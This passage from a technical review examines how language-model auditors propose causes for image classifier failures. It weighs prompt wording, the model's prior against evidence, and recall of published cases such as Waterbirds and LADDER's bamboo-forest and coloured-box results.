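There also seems to be no controlled comparison between asking for common causes and asking for surprising ones. Asking for surprising causes would presumably produce fewer stock categories, but it might instead produce causes that published papers describe as surprising, which are also familiar, from the literature. Or it might only reorder a long list, which would matter little if the test step checks every item.

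The number of answers requested is the only feature of the prompt's wording with a relevant controlled test. In the *GELDA* experiment, longer lists recovered more of the annotated attributes, but those were attributes of images, not causes of failure, and most were ordinary visual properties. The result supports asking for more answers to cover more known attributes, but it doesn't show that the extra answers include causes peculiar to a dataset.

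Molahasani and colleagues varied the number of scene descriptions and found that a middle range worked best and that too many lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. This result hardly applies to an auditor that tests each proposal separately, because scene descriptions aren't hypotheses and the drop in accuracy came from training on them.

If the prompt allows only a few answers, any categories it names should also have more influence, because the auditor could fill the list with them alone.

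Any measured effect of wording might also depend on the language model, so a prompt that broadens one model's list may not broaden another's. Molahasani and colleagues ran PRISM on CelebA with five language models, and accuracy for the worst-performing group ranged from 58.9% to 84.0%. Larger models didn't always do better. A Llama model listed at 70 billion parameters gave the lowest accuracy, below a DeepSeek model with 8 billion.

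### Similar effects in people

Psychologists have studied how the form of a question affects people's judgements about causes, and their experiments are better controlled than anything available for auditors. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition, vandalism and, last, all other problems. Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch.

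Participants who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. People mostly moved the missing probability to the branches they still saw. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

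Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general account in *Support Theory*. On their view, people attach probability to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, and the judged probability that hypothesis *A* is true rather than *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People tend to assign a hypothesis a higher total probability when its components are listed, even when the list adds no new possibilities. In one experiment, people gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%.

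SAIA's prompt is uneven in this way. It breaks demographic bias into race, gender and age, and technical bias into lighting, angle, scale and quality, but it describes spurious bias only in general terms. If language models respond as people do, they should propose more hypotheses from the detailed categories than from spurious bias, the category that would include a watermark.

Fox and Clemen (2005) identified a further effect, partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They argue that people start by dividing probability equally among the options in front of them and then adjust too little towards what they believe. A simplified version of this idea is

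stated probability = *w* × (share under an equal split) + (1 − *w*) × (actual belief),

where *w* measures how strongly the equal split affects the answer. Take invented numbers, with *w* at one half and a person who believes that demographic causes explain 10% of failures. If "demographic" is one of four headings, the equal split gives it 25%, and the stated probability is 17.5%. If race, gender and age each have their own heading, making six in all, the equal split gives them 50% together and the stated probability is 30%. The belief is the same in both cases. Fox and Clemen found that the effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

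These results don't transfer directly to auditors, because the participants assigned probabilities to options that someone else had written, whereas an auditor writes the options. Language models are also trained to follow instructions, so an auditor may treat a category named in the prompt as a request and include it without rating it any more likely. A list with two hypotheses under each heading could therefore come from following instructions or from rating the named categories as more likely.

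The experiments suggest a good test, which is to split or merge a prompt's headings while keeping its meaning fixed. If the share of demographic hypotheses rises when race, gender and age get separate headings, the form of the prompt is affecting the list. The fault-tree result probably applies most directly to the people who read an audit. An engineer may think a report arranged under four familiar headings is complete, even if they would have noticed the missing explanations when starting from a blank page.

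### Why an audit may still need named categories

A face classifier that fails more often for people with dark skin can do serious harm, even if skin tone is rarely the main cause of error across classifiers. An auditor that ranks causes only by how likely they are might leave out skin tone. There is a good case for checking for harms to protected groups in every audit, whether or not there is evidence of them. A fixed set of categories also makes audits comparable, because each target model undergoes the same checks.

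But mentioning a category in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it will be checked. The face description included gender, for example, but none of the three lists for "smiling" did. Compulsory checks are more reliable when they are written into the program that runs the tests, because they then run whatever the language model proposes. The system in *Biases in the Blind Spot* already allows this, since users can supply their own list of concepts and bypass the auditor's proposals.

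If the compulsory checks are handled separately, the prompt no longer needs to mention gender or skin tone and can ask only for causes missing from the fixed list. The auditor's answers would also be easier to interpret, because any stock category that still appeared could not have come from the prompt's examples.

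## How far evidence of actual failures changes the proposals

An auditor that sees the target model's errors should depend less on its prior. If it suspects poor lighting but the misclassified pictures are well lit, it can drop that explanation and look for another. Some experiments on a related task suggest that language models do this surprisingly little. Other experiments conflict with these results, and few of the experiments concern a model's failures.

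### Hypotheses with and without examples

*On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2025) compared the hypotheses that language models write after seeing labelled examples with those they write from a task description alone. The five tasks were to recognise unhealthy comments in online conversations, funny Reddit posts, genuine hotel reviews, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and image questions on which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o hallucinates. Hallucinating here means reporting an object that isn't in the picture.

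For each task, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) wrote five hypotheses about what distinguishes one class from the other. The researchers scored each hypothesis by giving it to a language model along with unseen cases and counting how often the model predicted the class correctly. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would score 50%. Deliberately absurd hypotheses, such as one that linked hallucination to pictures of trees and questions about music, scored about 50%, so the scores do depend on the content of the hypothesis.

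The study covered three ways of generating hypotheses:

- Direct prompting puts 30 labelled examples in a single prompt.
- Iterative refinement ranks the hypotheses by their accuracy on a separate validation set, returns the best five to the language model with the examples, and requests better ones. It does this three times.
- HypoGeniC, a method from earlier work, applies the current hypotheses to labelled examples and uses the cases they get wrong to prompt new hypotheses.

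The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of the five hypotheses, averaged over all five tasks and for the hallucination task alone.

| Method | All tasks, without examples | All tasks, with examples | Hallucination, without examples | Hallucination, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.62 | 68.56 | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
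| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 61.7 | 65.6 |

Across all tasks, examples made almost no difference to direct prompting or iterative refinement, and HypoGeniC did 1.5 points worse with them. With direct prompting, two other models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did slightly worse with examples. On the two tasks where Liu, Yu and He increased the number of examples from 10 to 100, accuracy stayed flat or fell.

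The examples didn't appear to make the hypotheses more novel. A language model rated their novelty at 2.45 out of 5 with examples and 2.67 without. Nine people who compared pairs of hypotheses on the three text tasks slightly preferred those written without examples. Liu, Yu and He conclude that the generating model's prior is the main influence on its hypotheses.

Only direct prompting compares some evidence with none, though. In the other two methods, the language model that saw no examples still received its earlier hypotheses ranked by how well they had worked on labelled data. With this feedback and no examples in the prompt, refinement raised the average accuracy of the five hypotheses from 62.1% to 66.8%. The data improved the list by providing scores for ideas the model already had. In an audit, this would mean that the target model's errors are more useful for testing explanations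 than for proposing them.

### The questions on which GPT-4o hallucinated

The hallucination task is the closest to an audit, because its hypotheses are about what makes a trained model fail. GPT-4o was both the auditor and the target model. Liu, Yu and He asked it whether particular objects were in pictures, collected the 437 picture-question pairs on which it hallucinated, and added 437 on which it did not.

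Under direct prompting, the best hypothesis scored 63.7% without examples and 63.8% with them. Examples lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for iterative refinement and raised it by 3.9 points for HypoGeniC. With 374 test cases, a single accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. Averaged over the three methods, accuracy was 64.1% without examples and 64.4% with them.

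Liu, Yu and He report one randomly chosen hypothesis from each condition. Without examples, GPT-4o suggested that hallucinations are more likely when the object is partly hidden or in a cluttered environment. With examples, it suggested that they are more likely when the background is complex or cluttered. Both are familiar explanations, and GPT-4o could easily have proposed the second from the task description alone.

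One pair is only anecdotal evidence, and the two prompts differed in other ways besides the examples. The prompt with examples asked only about objects that GPT-4o falsely claimed to see, while the other also asked about objects it overlooked. The prompt without examples also asked for patterns found in "common hallucination cases", which resembles the wording in Classifier-to-Bias that favours common issues. These differences could hide a small benefit from the examples or make one appear where there was none.

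GPT-4o predicted its own hallucinations with 57.8% accuracy when it had no hypothesis, and the average hypothesis from direct prompting scored 59.4% without examples and 58.3% with them. So most of the hypotheses explained very little. These hallucinations may have no cause that can be stated in a sentence, in which case no evidence could have helped. If they do have one, GPT-4o did not find it from 30 labelled examples.

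### Flipped labels

A stricter test of whether a language model uses its evidence is to give it wrong evidence. Liu, Yu and He swapped the labels on the examples, labeling genuine hotel reviews as deceptive, for instance, and deceptive ones as genuine. A model that relied on these examples would describe the wrong class, so its hypotheses would be right about as often as normal ones are wrong. Hypotheses written from correct labels averaged 62.7% accuracy, so such a model's accuracy should fall to about 37%.

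Accuracy fell to 60.0%. By a rough calculation, about one in nine hypotheses followed the labels, assuming each hypothesis either followed them completely or ignored them. This also assumes that following the labels produced reversed hypotheses. If it produced useless ones that scored 50% instead, the share would be about one in five. With a different layout, where each label was written beside its example, accuracy fell by less than one point.

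Flipping the labels changed nearly half of the predictions about hotel reviews but few in the other four tasks. GPT-4o could barely tell genuine reviews from invented ones without a hypothesis (51.4%), so its prior may have been weakest on that task. A weak prior can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o did little better on chest X-rays (56.0%), where flipping the labels changed few predictions.

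On the hallucination task, the second layout gave an average accuracy of 57.0% with correct labels and 57.8% with flipped ones. GPT-4o's hypotheses evidently depended little on which questions it had actually got wrong. However, these hypotheses predicted very little even with correct labels, so flipping the labels had little room to lower accuracy.

In a smaller case study, Liu, Yu and He gave GPT-4o six texts labelled as positive in sentiment, zero to five of which were actually negative. They asked it for a hypothesis about positive sentiment and the examples that supported it, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. GPT-4o consistently avoided citing the mislabelled texts. When five of the six texts were negative, it cited one positive text on average, which was the only one left.

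This behaviour is sensible, because five wrong labels can't change what "positive sentiment" means, and a person given the same texts would suspect a labelling mistake. But "pictures this classifier gets wrong" don't have to be dark or cluttered by definition, so an auditor has no comparable reason to discard failures that don't fit its expectations. The case study is therefore weak evidence about audits, and the flipped hallucination labels are more relevant despite their low scores.

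Language models can learn reversed labels when they only have to apply them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of model architectures, swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" in the examples and scored models on the swapped labels. All the models tested learned the new rule on tasks that required understanding a text. These models were different from GPT-4o and much smaller, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it raises the possibility that a model can learn a pattern from examples well enough to predict with it and still give a conventional explanation.

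### What equal accuracy can hide

Hypotheses proposed with and without examples can differ even if they are equally accurate. For pneumonia, GPT-4o proposed fluid around the lungs without examples and air-filled airways visible within cloudy areas with them. For Reddit, it proposed surprising punchlines without examples and wordplay with them. An auditor's list of causes could likewise change while its average accuracy stayed the same. This would matter for an audit because a new true cause is valuable even if it explains only a few errors.

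The scoring may also hide differences, because a language model that knows what pneumonia looks like can make up for a vague hypothesis. Liu, Yu and He checked this by removing the task from the scoring prompt and asking only whether each case matched the described pattern. The best hypothesis for X-rays then scored clearly higher with examples (80.8%) than without (75.6%), but the best one for hallucinations scored lower with examples (57.5%) than without (63.1%). Averaged over the five tasks, the two conditions still differed little.

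Data adds little when the model's prior is already right. For example, personal attacks do make comments unhealthy, and a model trained on millions of online arguments can propose this without seeing 30 more. Liu, Yu and He limit their main claim to tasks on which the models had plenty of relevant training data. In the opposite kind of case, such as the carton watermark, even one or two pictures could help a great deal.

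Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much larger benefits from data in *HypoBench*, a separate benchmark for hypothesis generation. They used seven real tasks, including deceptive reviews, AI-generated text, retweets and paper citations, and tested the hypotheses on cases from a different distribution than the examples.

| Language model | Task description alone | Direct prompting with examples | HypoGeniC with examples |
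|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.35 | 66.09 | 71.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 63.43 | 74.47 | 77.81 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 62.80 | 68.24 | 72.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (70B) | 62.91 | 61.62 | 70.00 |

These are average accuracies in per cent. Adding examples to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy by 11 points and lowered the DeepSeek model's by about one, while HypoGeniC helped all four models. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the prior dominates, unless the prior's influence depends on the task and the model. For example, it may be harder to work out from general knowledge which posts people share than which comments are insulting. Using several hypotheses at once doesn't explain the conflict, because Liu, Yu and He also tried that and found no benefit from examples under direct prompting (66.3% without, 65.7% with).

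Neither benchmark includes an image classifier's errors, so choosing between them for an audit mainly means choosing the closer analogy. An audit for stock categories resembles the familiar tasks, where a model can do well without examining the evidence. An audit for dataset-specific causes should resemble the tasks where examining the evidence helps, provided that the auditor notices the relevant details.

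### Evidence in an image audit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to an actual audit in *SliceLens*. Their system, which they renamed GH-ESD in a revised version, looks for error slices in models that locate or outline objects in pictures. It draws its failure hypotheses from two sources.

The knowledge-driven source is a language model that receives only a task description, such as "bicycle detection". It proposes some conditions specific enough to test directly, such as a bicycle at night or a bicycle lying on the ground. It also proposes broader attributes whose values must come from the data, such as what is blocking the view of the bicycle.

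The data-driven source fills in those values:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, looks at particular regions in a sample of the images and writes captions about one of the proposed attributes.
2. A language model extracts values from the captions, such as "by a car" or "by a person", and merges duplicates.
3. A language model turns each value into a testable phrase, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".

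The data-driven hypotheses still depend on the language model's prior. The captions describe a sample of images that may not be failures, and they focus on attributes the language model named beforehand. If it never lists text or markings, the captioner will describe the lighting on a carton but may well omit the Chinese characters. The system's opening prompt also suggests backgrounds, image quality, environmental conditions and camera conditions, so the list is likely to include familiar attributes like these.

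Zhang and colleagues tested each source of hypotheses separately on object detection. Experts had defined 21 error slices after studying the mistakes of several detectors, and annotators had checked which objects belonged to each. The test measured precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked objects that belong to it. Knowledge-driven hypotheses alone scored 0.62, data-driven ones alone scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73. Zhang and colleagues report a 14% overlap between the patterns from the two sources.

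Adding the evidence raised the score by 0.11 over knowledge alone. The small overlap also suggests that the captions led to hypotheses the language model had not written on its own. But 0.62 is a strong score for prior knowledge without any pictures.

The result partly reflects the choice of benchmark. Its slices include partly hidden bicycles, tilted faces and red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs, all of which someone could plausibly guess from the task. A benchmark of dataset-specific oddities might well reverse the order of the two sources. Precision at 10 also depends on how well the system finds matching objects, so a low score could come from the test step instead of the proposals. In a companion test on outlining objects, the system scored zero for surfboards on land, even though an unexpected background is among the most familiar causes of failure.

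Results on image classifiers are even harder to credit to evidence. SliceLens scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.86 for LADDER, another system that uses a language model. But its task description stated that the dataset's makers had cut birds out of photographs and placed them on different backgrounds, which almost reveals the cause. For NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and vehicle routes in varied settings, the description listed all six settings, including grass, rock and dim lighting. Three language models from different companies scored between 0.67 and 0.69 with this description, so the choice of model made little difference to the score.

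### When the evidence contradicts expectation

A strong prior should give way to enough contrary evidence, and probability theory specifies how much is enough. When an auditor compares two possible causes, its odds after seeing the evidence should be

prior odds × (probability of the evidence if *A* is the cause / probability of the evidence if *B* is the cause).

Suppose an auditor initially rates a watermark as 50 times less likely than lighting to be the cause of a classifier's errors. It then sees well-lit, watermarked pictures that the classifier gets wrong, each three times as likely if the watermark is the cause as if lighting is. Four independent pictures like this favour the watermark by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, making it the more likely cause by 81 to 50. An auditor that still ranks lighting first after 20 such pictures is not using the evidence properly. But this calculation only compares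 causes the auditor has already included. If watermarks are not among them, the pictures can count against lighting without supporting another cause.

The synthetic tasks in *HypoBench* come close to this situation. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated rules with random weights or random branching and hid them in the data, so general knowledge can't reveal which rule they drew. The score multiplies the share of true features that a method finds by how accurately it describes their effects, much like the coverage formula for audits. The best system recovered 93.8% of the hidden rules in the easiest versions and 38.8% in the hardest, where the rules were more complex or harder to see. This suggests that language models can learn an arbitrary pattern from data if it is simple enough.

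The features in these rules were still familiar, though. A rule about university admission might depend on a top mark in mathematics or on a publication, and a model could list both before seeing any applicants. It needed the data only to learn which features mattered and how. Similarly, learning that a classifier fails in front of water is easier when "background" is already on the list of possible causes than thinking of a supplier's watermark. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) found that a GPT model wrote better hypotheses from real measurements than from shuffled or withheld ones, but this result has a similar limit because every possible hypothesis followed a fixed template.

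*DiscoverPhysics*, a 2026 benchmark, draws the same distinction for physics. It criticizes earlier tests for mostly keeping the standard laws and changing the numbers in them, so that a model could succeed without a new idea. The benchmark instead simulates worlds with unusual force laws. An agent places test particles in these worlds, watches how they move and has to revise its first guess.

Models do badly when nobody tells them that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes simulated worlds with altered physical laws, where language models could move objects and build tools but received no research task and no hint about the changes. Only one of the twelve models made any discoveries. A strong prior may explain this, but the models may also have failed to run an experiment that would reveal the changes, or to work out a complete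 law from what they saw. An auditor has an easier start because it knows that the target model fails and only has to explain why.

The cleanest design for separating a prior from evidence comes from *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026), which tests models that predict how a video will continue. The researchers show a model a video that demonstrates one rule of motion, then half a second of a new scene in which two objects have not yet collided. That half-second looks identical under the demonstrated rule and a rule common in training, but the motion after the collision clearly differs, so the model's prediction shows which rule it is using. The models favored the rule common in training. They are not language models and don't write hypotheses. No one seems to have run the equivalent test on an auditor, which would use the same photographs and task description with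 two sets of errors, one that fits a stock category and one that fits only a cause peculiar to the dataset.

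## What knowledge of published failures adds and hides

An auditor that names the right cause may have inferred it from the target model's errors or recalled it from a description of the same failure in its training text. The two cases are hard to tell apart because researchers mostly test auditors on a few well-known datasets whose causes of failure are already published.

### The famous cases and how they began

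The best-known case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a paper about training classifiers that do well on every subgroup. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) repeats this procedure with cleaner backgrounds. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A classifier can do well on such pictures by using the background, but it then fails on a duck in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues built this cause of failure into the dataset deliberately, so nobody had to discover it.

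For *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether explanations help people notice that a classifier is bad. They chose its 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

Nobody planted the link between blond hair and gender in CelebA, but it was unsurprising because anyone could see it in the dataset's labels. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Wang and Batmanghelich, 2024) reports that women appear in 94% of the blond portraits.

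The medical cases did begin as surprises peculiar to particular datasets:

- **Rulers.** Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them.
- **Hospital markers.** Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, found that networks could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from almost every time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital, so recognising the hospital helped to predict the disease.
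- **Chest drains.** A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a classifier did much worse on patients who had the condition but no tube. (The revised version of *LADDER* credits this pattern to an economics paper on brain drain, evidently by mistake.)

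An auditor that has read about these cases can propose causes that a newcomer would not think of from the task description alone, such as rulers when the task is to classify skin lesions. The carton watermark may already have been added to the list of possible causes in this way.

The literature also misrepresents how often each cause matters. Waterbirds and the husky classifier are famous partly because researchers built them to have a strong, simple fault. Researchers also keep reusing them. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) still uses Waterbirds as a test, six years after its release. The number of papers about birds on the wrong background therefore largely reflects researchers' habits, and a language model that has read dozens of them has learned little about ordinary classifiers.

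*StarFT* (2025) gives an idea of which spurious correlations a language model lists without seeing a dataset. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for possible spurious correlations in natural images, in one word each, and then for 20 keywords of each type. They worked mainly with background, texture and resolution. Their background descriptions include snow twice and the beach twice, alongside farmland, busy roads and historical landmarks. The snow might come from the husky case, or from general knowledge of where people take photographs. The researchers chose which three types to keep, so the result is not a clean measure of the model's prior.

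### What LADDER shows its language model

Ghosh and colleagues first posted LADDER in August 2024 and later revised the paper, adding a dataset of mammograms and a synthetic test. The system works bottom-up, but its language model sees sentences instead of pictures. For the class "landbird", the proposal step goes as follows:

1. LADDER translates the classifier's internal representation of each picture into the space of CLIP, where it can compare pictures with sentences. The translation is a linear map with an added constant, which LADDER fits to the training images by least squares.
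2. It averages the translated representations of the landbirds that the classifier got right and subtracts the average for those it got wrong. The result, Δ = mean(right) − mean(wrong), points towards whatever the first group has and the second lacks.
3. It searches a pool of captions for the sentences that best match Δ, meaning those whose CLIP representations have the largest dot product with it. The captions need not belong to the pictures. For chest X-rays, the pool consists of radiologists' reports.
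4. A language model such as GPT-4o reads the retrieved sentences and lists attributes towards which the classifier may be biased. It also writes five test sentences for each attribute.

The prompt in step 4 states the task and the type of image, for example bird species and natural images, and briefly explains where the sentences came from. Ghosh and colleagues left out the dataset's name and words such as "water", "land", "gender", "tube" and "background" because these might bias the answers. Their prompt is much more careful than those for SAIA and SliceLens, which include such hints.

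LADDER then tests each hypothesis without collecting new pictures. It averages the five test sentences into a single vector *T* and gives every picture of the class the score

*s* = *x* · *T*,

where *x* is the picture's translated representation. Pictures that score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. If the classifier makes many more errors on them than on the class as a whole, they form an error slice. For instance, accuracy was 97.3% on waterbirds that counted as flying and 68.6% on the others. On patients with a pneumothorax, it was about 98% with a chest drain and 31% without.

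These gaps don't establish causes. The score depends on the classifier's own representation, which LADDER had already used to select the sentences. A picture that the classifier represents badly may score low on almost any sentence about birds, so some gap is likely whatever the attribute. The test sentences also mix attributes. One for yellow landbirds is "A vivid yellow bird in the middle of a green forest", and one for flying landbirds describes a bird flying low over a river. A gap for "yellow" could therefore come from the forest. These problems may not matter to someone who only wants to find groups of difficult pictures.

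### The bamboo forest

For the landbird class, LADDER's language model proposed that the classifier was biased towards these attributes:

- a bamboo forest
- yellow colour
- a bird perching on a tree branch
- a bird in flight
- a bird perching on top of a tree.

Colour and pose are attributes that would suit almost any set of bird pictures. Bamboo is a cause specific to this dataset, although it falls within the stock category of background. Sagawa and colleagues took their land scenes from two categories of the Places photograph collection, one of which was bamboo forest, so bamboo appears behind landbirds far more often in the dataset than a birdwatcher would see it.

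A language model that knew only that land was the spurious feature would probably not suggest bamboo. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* reuses land prompts that GPT-4 wrote for an earlier paper, and these mention forest, mountain, terrain and ground. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 was writing variations on a known answer rather than looking for a cause.

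LADDER identified the bamboo mostly through retrieval, since the captions it passed to the language model already mentioned it. But the language model kept that detail, whereas a model with a strong preference for stock categories might have generalised the captions to "forest" or "outdoor setting". Ghosh and colleagues tried four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) and found that all four often picked out the bamboo forest.

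An automatic comparison then failed to pick out the bamboo forest hypothesis. Ghosh and colleagues ranked the hypotheses by how similar their wording was to the true cause, "land". For the same type of classifier, the top three were flight, the top of a tree and a tree branch. A person would surely have ranked the bamboo forest above a bird in flight. Guimard and colleagues had similar trouble when they matched Llama's proposals to CelebA's labels.

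### Why success on Waterbirds is weak evidence

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor can name a possible bias without seeing any pictures or errors. Its system, RoboShot, corrects models like CLIP without labelled pictures. For Waterbirds, RoboShot asks a language model for the "biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds", and the paper's example answer is water background and land background. The example is illustrative and doesn't measure a success rate. The answer could have come from memory of the benchmark, knowledge of where ducks live, or just the word "waterbird".

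LADDER's prompt removes that last clue by referring to "bird species", but the first remains, because anyone who knows the field will think of Waterbirds when asked to explain the biases of a bird classifier.

A correct proposal is weaker evidence of discovery the more likely the auditor was to make it anyway. Let *p*₁ be the probability that an auditor using the evidence proposes the cause, and *p*₀ the probability that an auditor ignoring the evidence does. A correct proposal multiplies the odds that the auditor used the evidence by *p*₁ / *p*₀. Suppose these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95 for "background", and 0.90 and 0.02 for "bamboo forest". Proposing "background" raises the odds by only 4%, while proposing "bamboo forest" raises them 45-fold. Naming one unusual item from the captions can therefore be better evidence of discovery than naming the official answer every time.

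Better accuracy after a repair also does not show whether the language model discovered the cause of a failure or remembered it, because a remembered cause would be just as useful for the repair. For example, LADDER raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds from 69.1% to 91.4% by retraining the classifier's last layer on images that it had balanced according to its hypotheses.

RoboShot makes this clear, because it improves predictions by removing the direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to the language model's guess. Adila and colleagues work through the case of a landbird over water, whose representation is

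*x* = 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird.

CLIP's representation of the word "waterbird" also contains some water, so the picture scores 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, and the prediction is wrong. The guessed direction need not be exact. Adila and colleagues use 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird, and subtracting the part of *x* that lies along it leaves about

−0.02 water + 0.22 landbird.

The picture now scores 0.14 for landbird and −0.14 for waterbird. The prediction is right, and nobody has examined a single error.

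Ghosh and colleagues take the agreement among their four language models as a sign that LADDER is robust. The agreement does suggest that the choice of model matters little, but it doesn't show whether the models relied on the retrieved sentences or on memory. They would agree in either case, because all four received the same sentences and were probably trained on many of the same papers.

### Telling recall from discovery

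Three controls would help.

| Control | If the auditor is recalling | If it is using the evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt without the evidence | The list stays much the same | Items such as the bamboo forest disappear | "Background" may stay in either case because it is easy to guess |
| Disguised class names | The famous cause disappears | The cause stays on the list | The disguise also blocks sensible reasoning about the subject |
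| A new dataset with an unpublished cause | The auditor misses the cause | The auditor finds it | The dataset loses its value once papers describe it |

Ghosh and colleagues do not report a run without the retrieved sentences. This control would be cheap, since they put the cost of GPT-4o's hypotheses for all six datasets at $2.51. It is also worth running because labelled examples made so little difference in the experiments by Liu, Yu and He.

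Disguising the classes is difficult. If an experimenter replaced "bird species" with "type A or type B", the captions would still be full of references to birds. Replacing every mention of a bird with an invented word might work, although the language model might still identify the subject from mentions of branches and wings. A disguise would be even more awkward in medicine, where "pneumothorax" names the class and also indicates which treatments the auditor should consider.

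One result offers some evidence against pure recall. In a variant of LADDER, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the radiologists' reports with descriptions of the X-rays written by two other models, and LADDER did worse. If the language model had just been recalling chest drains, poorer evidence should have made little difference to its list. But this variant also dropped the comparison between correct and incorrect predictions and described only images that the classifier got right. The scores also cover the test step, so the loss may not come from the proposals. On natural images, where the language model could more easily guess the answer, the same change made little difference.

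Results on ordinary ImageNet classes are hard to interpret, even though these classes have no standard answer to remember. For "stethoscope", LADDER proposed that the classifier relied on the Littmann brand. Accuracy was 95.2% on pictures that matched this hypothesis and 51.3% on the rest. A brand is not a stock category, but a language model that knows about stethoscopes will know of Littmann, and a legible brand name probably goes with a close, clear photograph of the instrument. The published results also need checking, because the entries for "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, include a black ant, a yellow flower and green leaves, with nearly the same accuracies as in the table for ants.

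### The yellow box and the red box

The revised version of *LADDER* includes a test that rules out recall more convincingly. Ghosh and colleagues divided bird photographs into waterbirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, and all other birds. They drew a yellow box and a red box on every picture. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of the training pictures of other birds, while the boxes were in random positions in the pictures of waterbirds. The classifier learned to use the arrangement and did worse on pictures without it, though its average accuracy was 85.6%.

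LADDER's language model then proposed five biases:

- the position of the red and yellow boxes relative to each other
- small birds
- overlapping boxes
- the position of the boxes relative to the bird
- birds on branches.

The first is right, except that it doesn't say which box should be on the left. No paper had described this cause, so the language model can't have remembered it. The result also shows that LADDER can express a relation between two objects. Ghosh and colleagues point out that tools based on image tags would record only whether the boxes were present.

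GPT-4o had already described the boxes and their positions in its captions for the validation pictures, so the result doesn't show that the language model noticed them. The language model had to decide which of the recurring details might matter. That is still a real task, and nobody would propose coloured boxes from the words "bird species" alone. But brightly coloured boxes are hard for any captioner to miss, so a faint watermark on a carton would be a much more realistic test.

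Two of the five hypotheses concern the birds' size and the branches they sit on, which an auditor might suggest for any bird classifier. Familiar explanations therefore took up part of the list even though the captions contained an obvious artificial cause. These explanations may also have come from the captions, but we can't tell without a run that omits them.

The test used one dataset and one planted pattern. It supports the claim that LADDER can report an unpublished cause when the captions describe it, but it doesn't show how often LADDER would do so, or what would happen if the captions mentioned the cause only occasionally.

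### Causes that a caption leaves out

An engineer auditing a real X-ray classifier wants the right cause and has little reason to care whether the language model remembered it from a paper. Published failures also recur in medicine because hospitals use the same treatments. Hospitals everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a drain, so classifiers trained in different countries can learn the same shortcut of relying on the drain. A language model that knows how doctors treat the condition may propose the drain as the cause without having read about the failure.

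RoboShot provides some evidence that such knowledge is useful even without examples of errors. Adila and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 15.98% on average across nine image and text datasets. Part of this gain comes from a second question, about the true characteristics of each class, so the gain overstates the value of the guessed biases alone.

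Prior knowledge matters most when the evidence leaves out the cause. A radiologist's report describes the patient and rarely mentions the scanner. Guimard and colleagues suggested that a language model could propose the hospital or the imaging device as a cause, and the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows why it should. LADDER's usual procedure would have trouble doing this. For mammograms, its pool of text consisted of standard sentences about findings such as masses and calcifications, so a search could not have returned a sentence about equipment.

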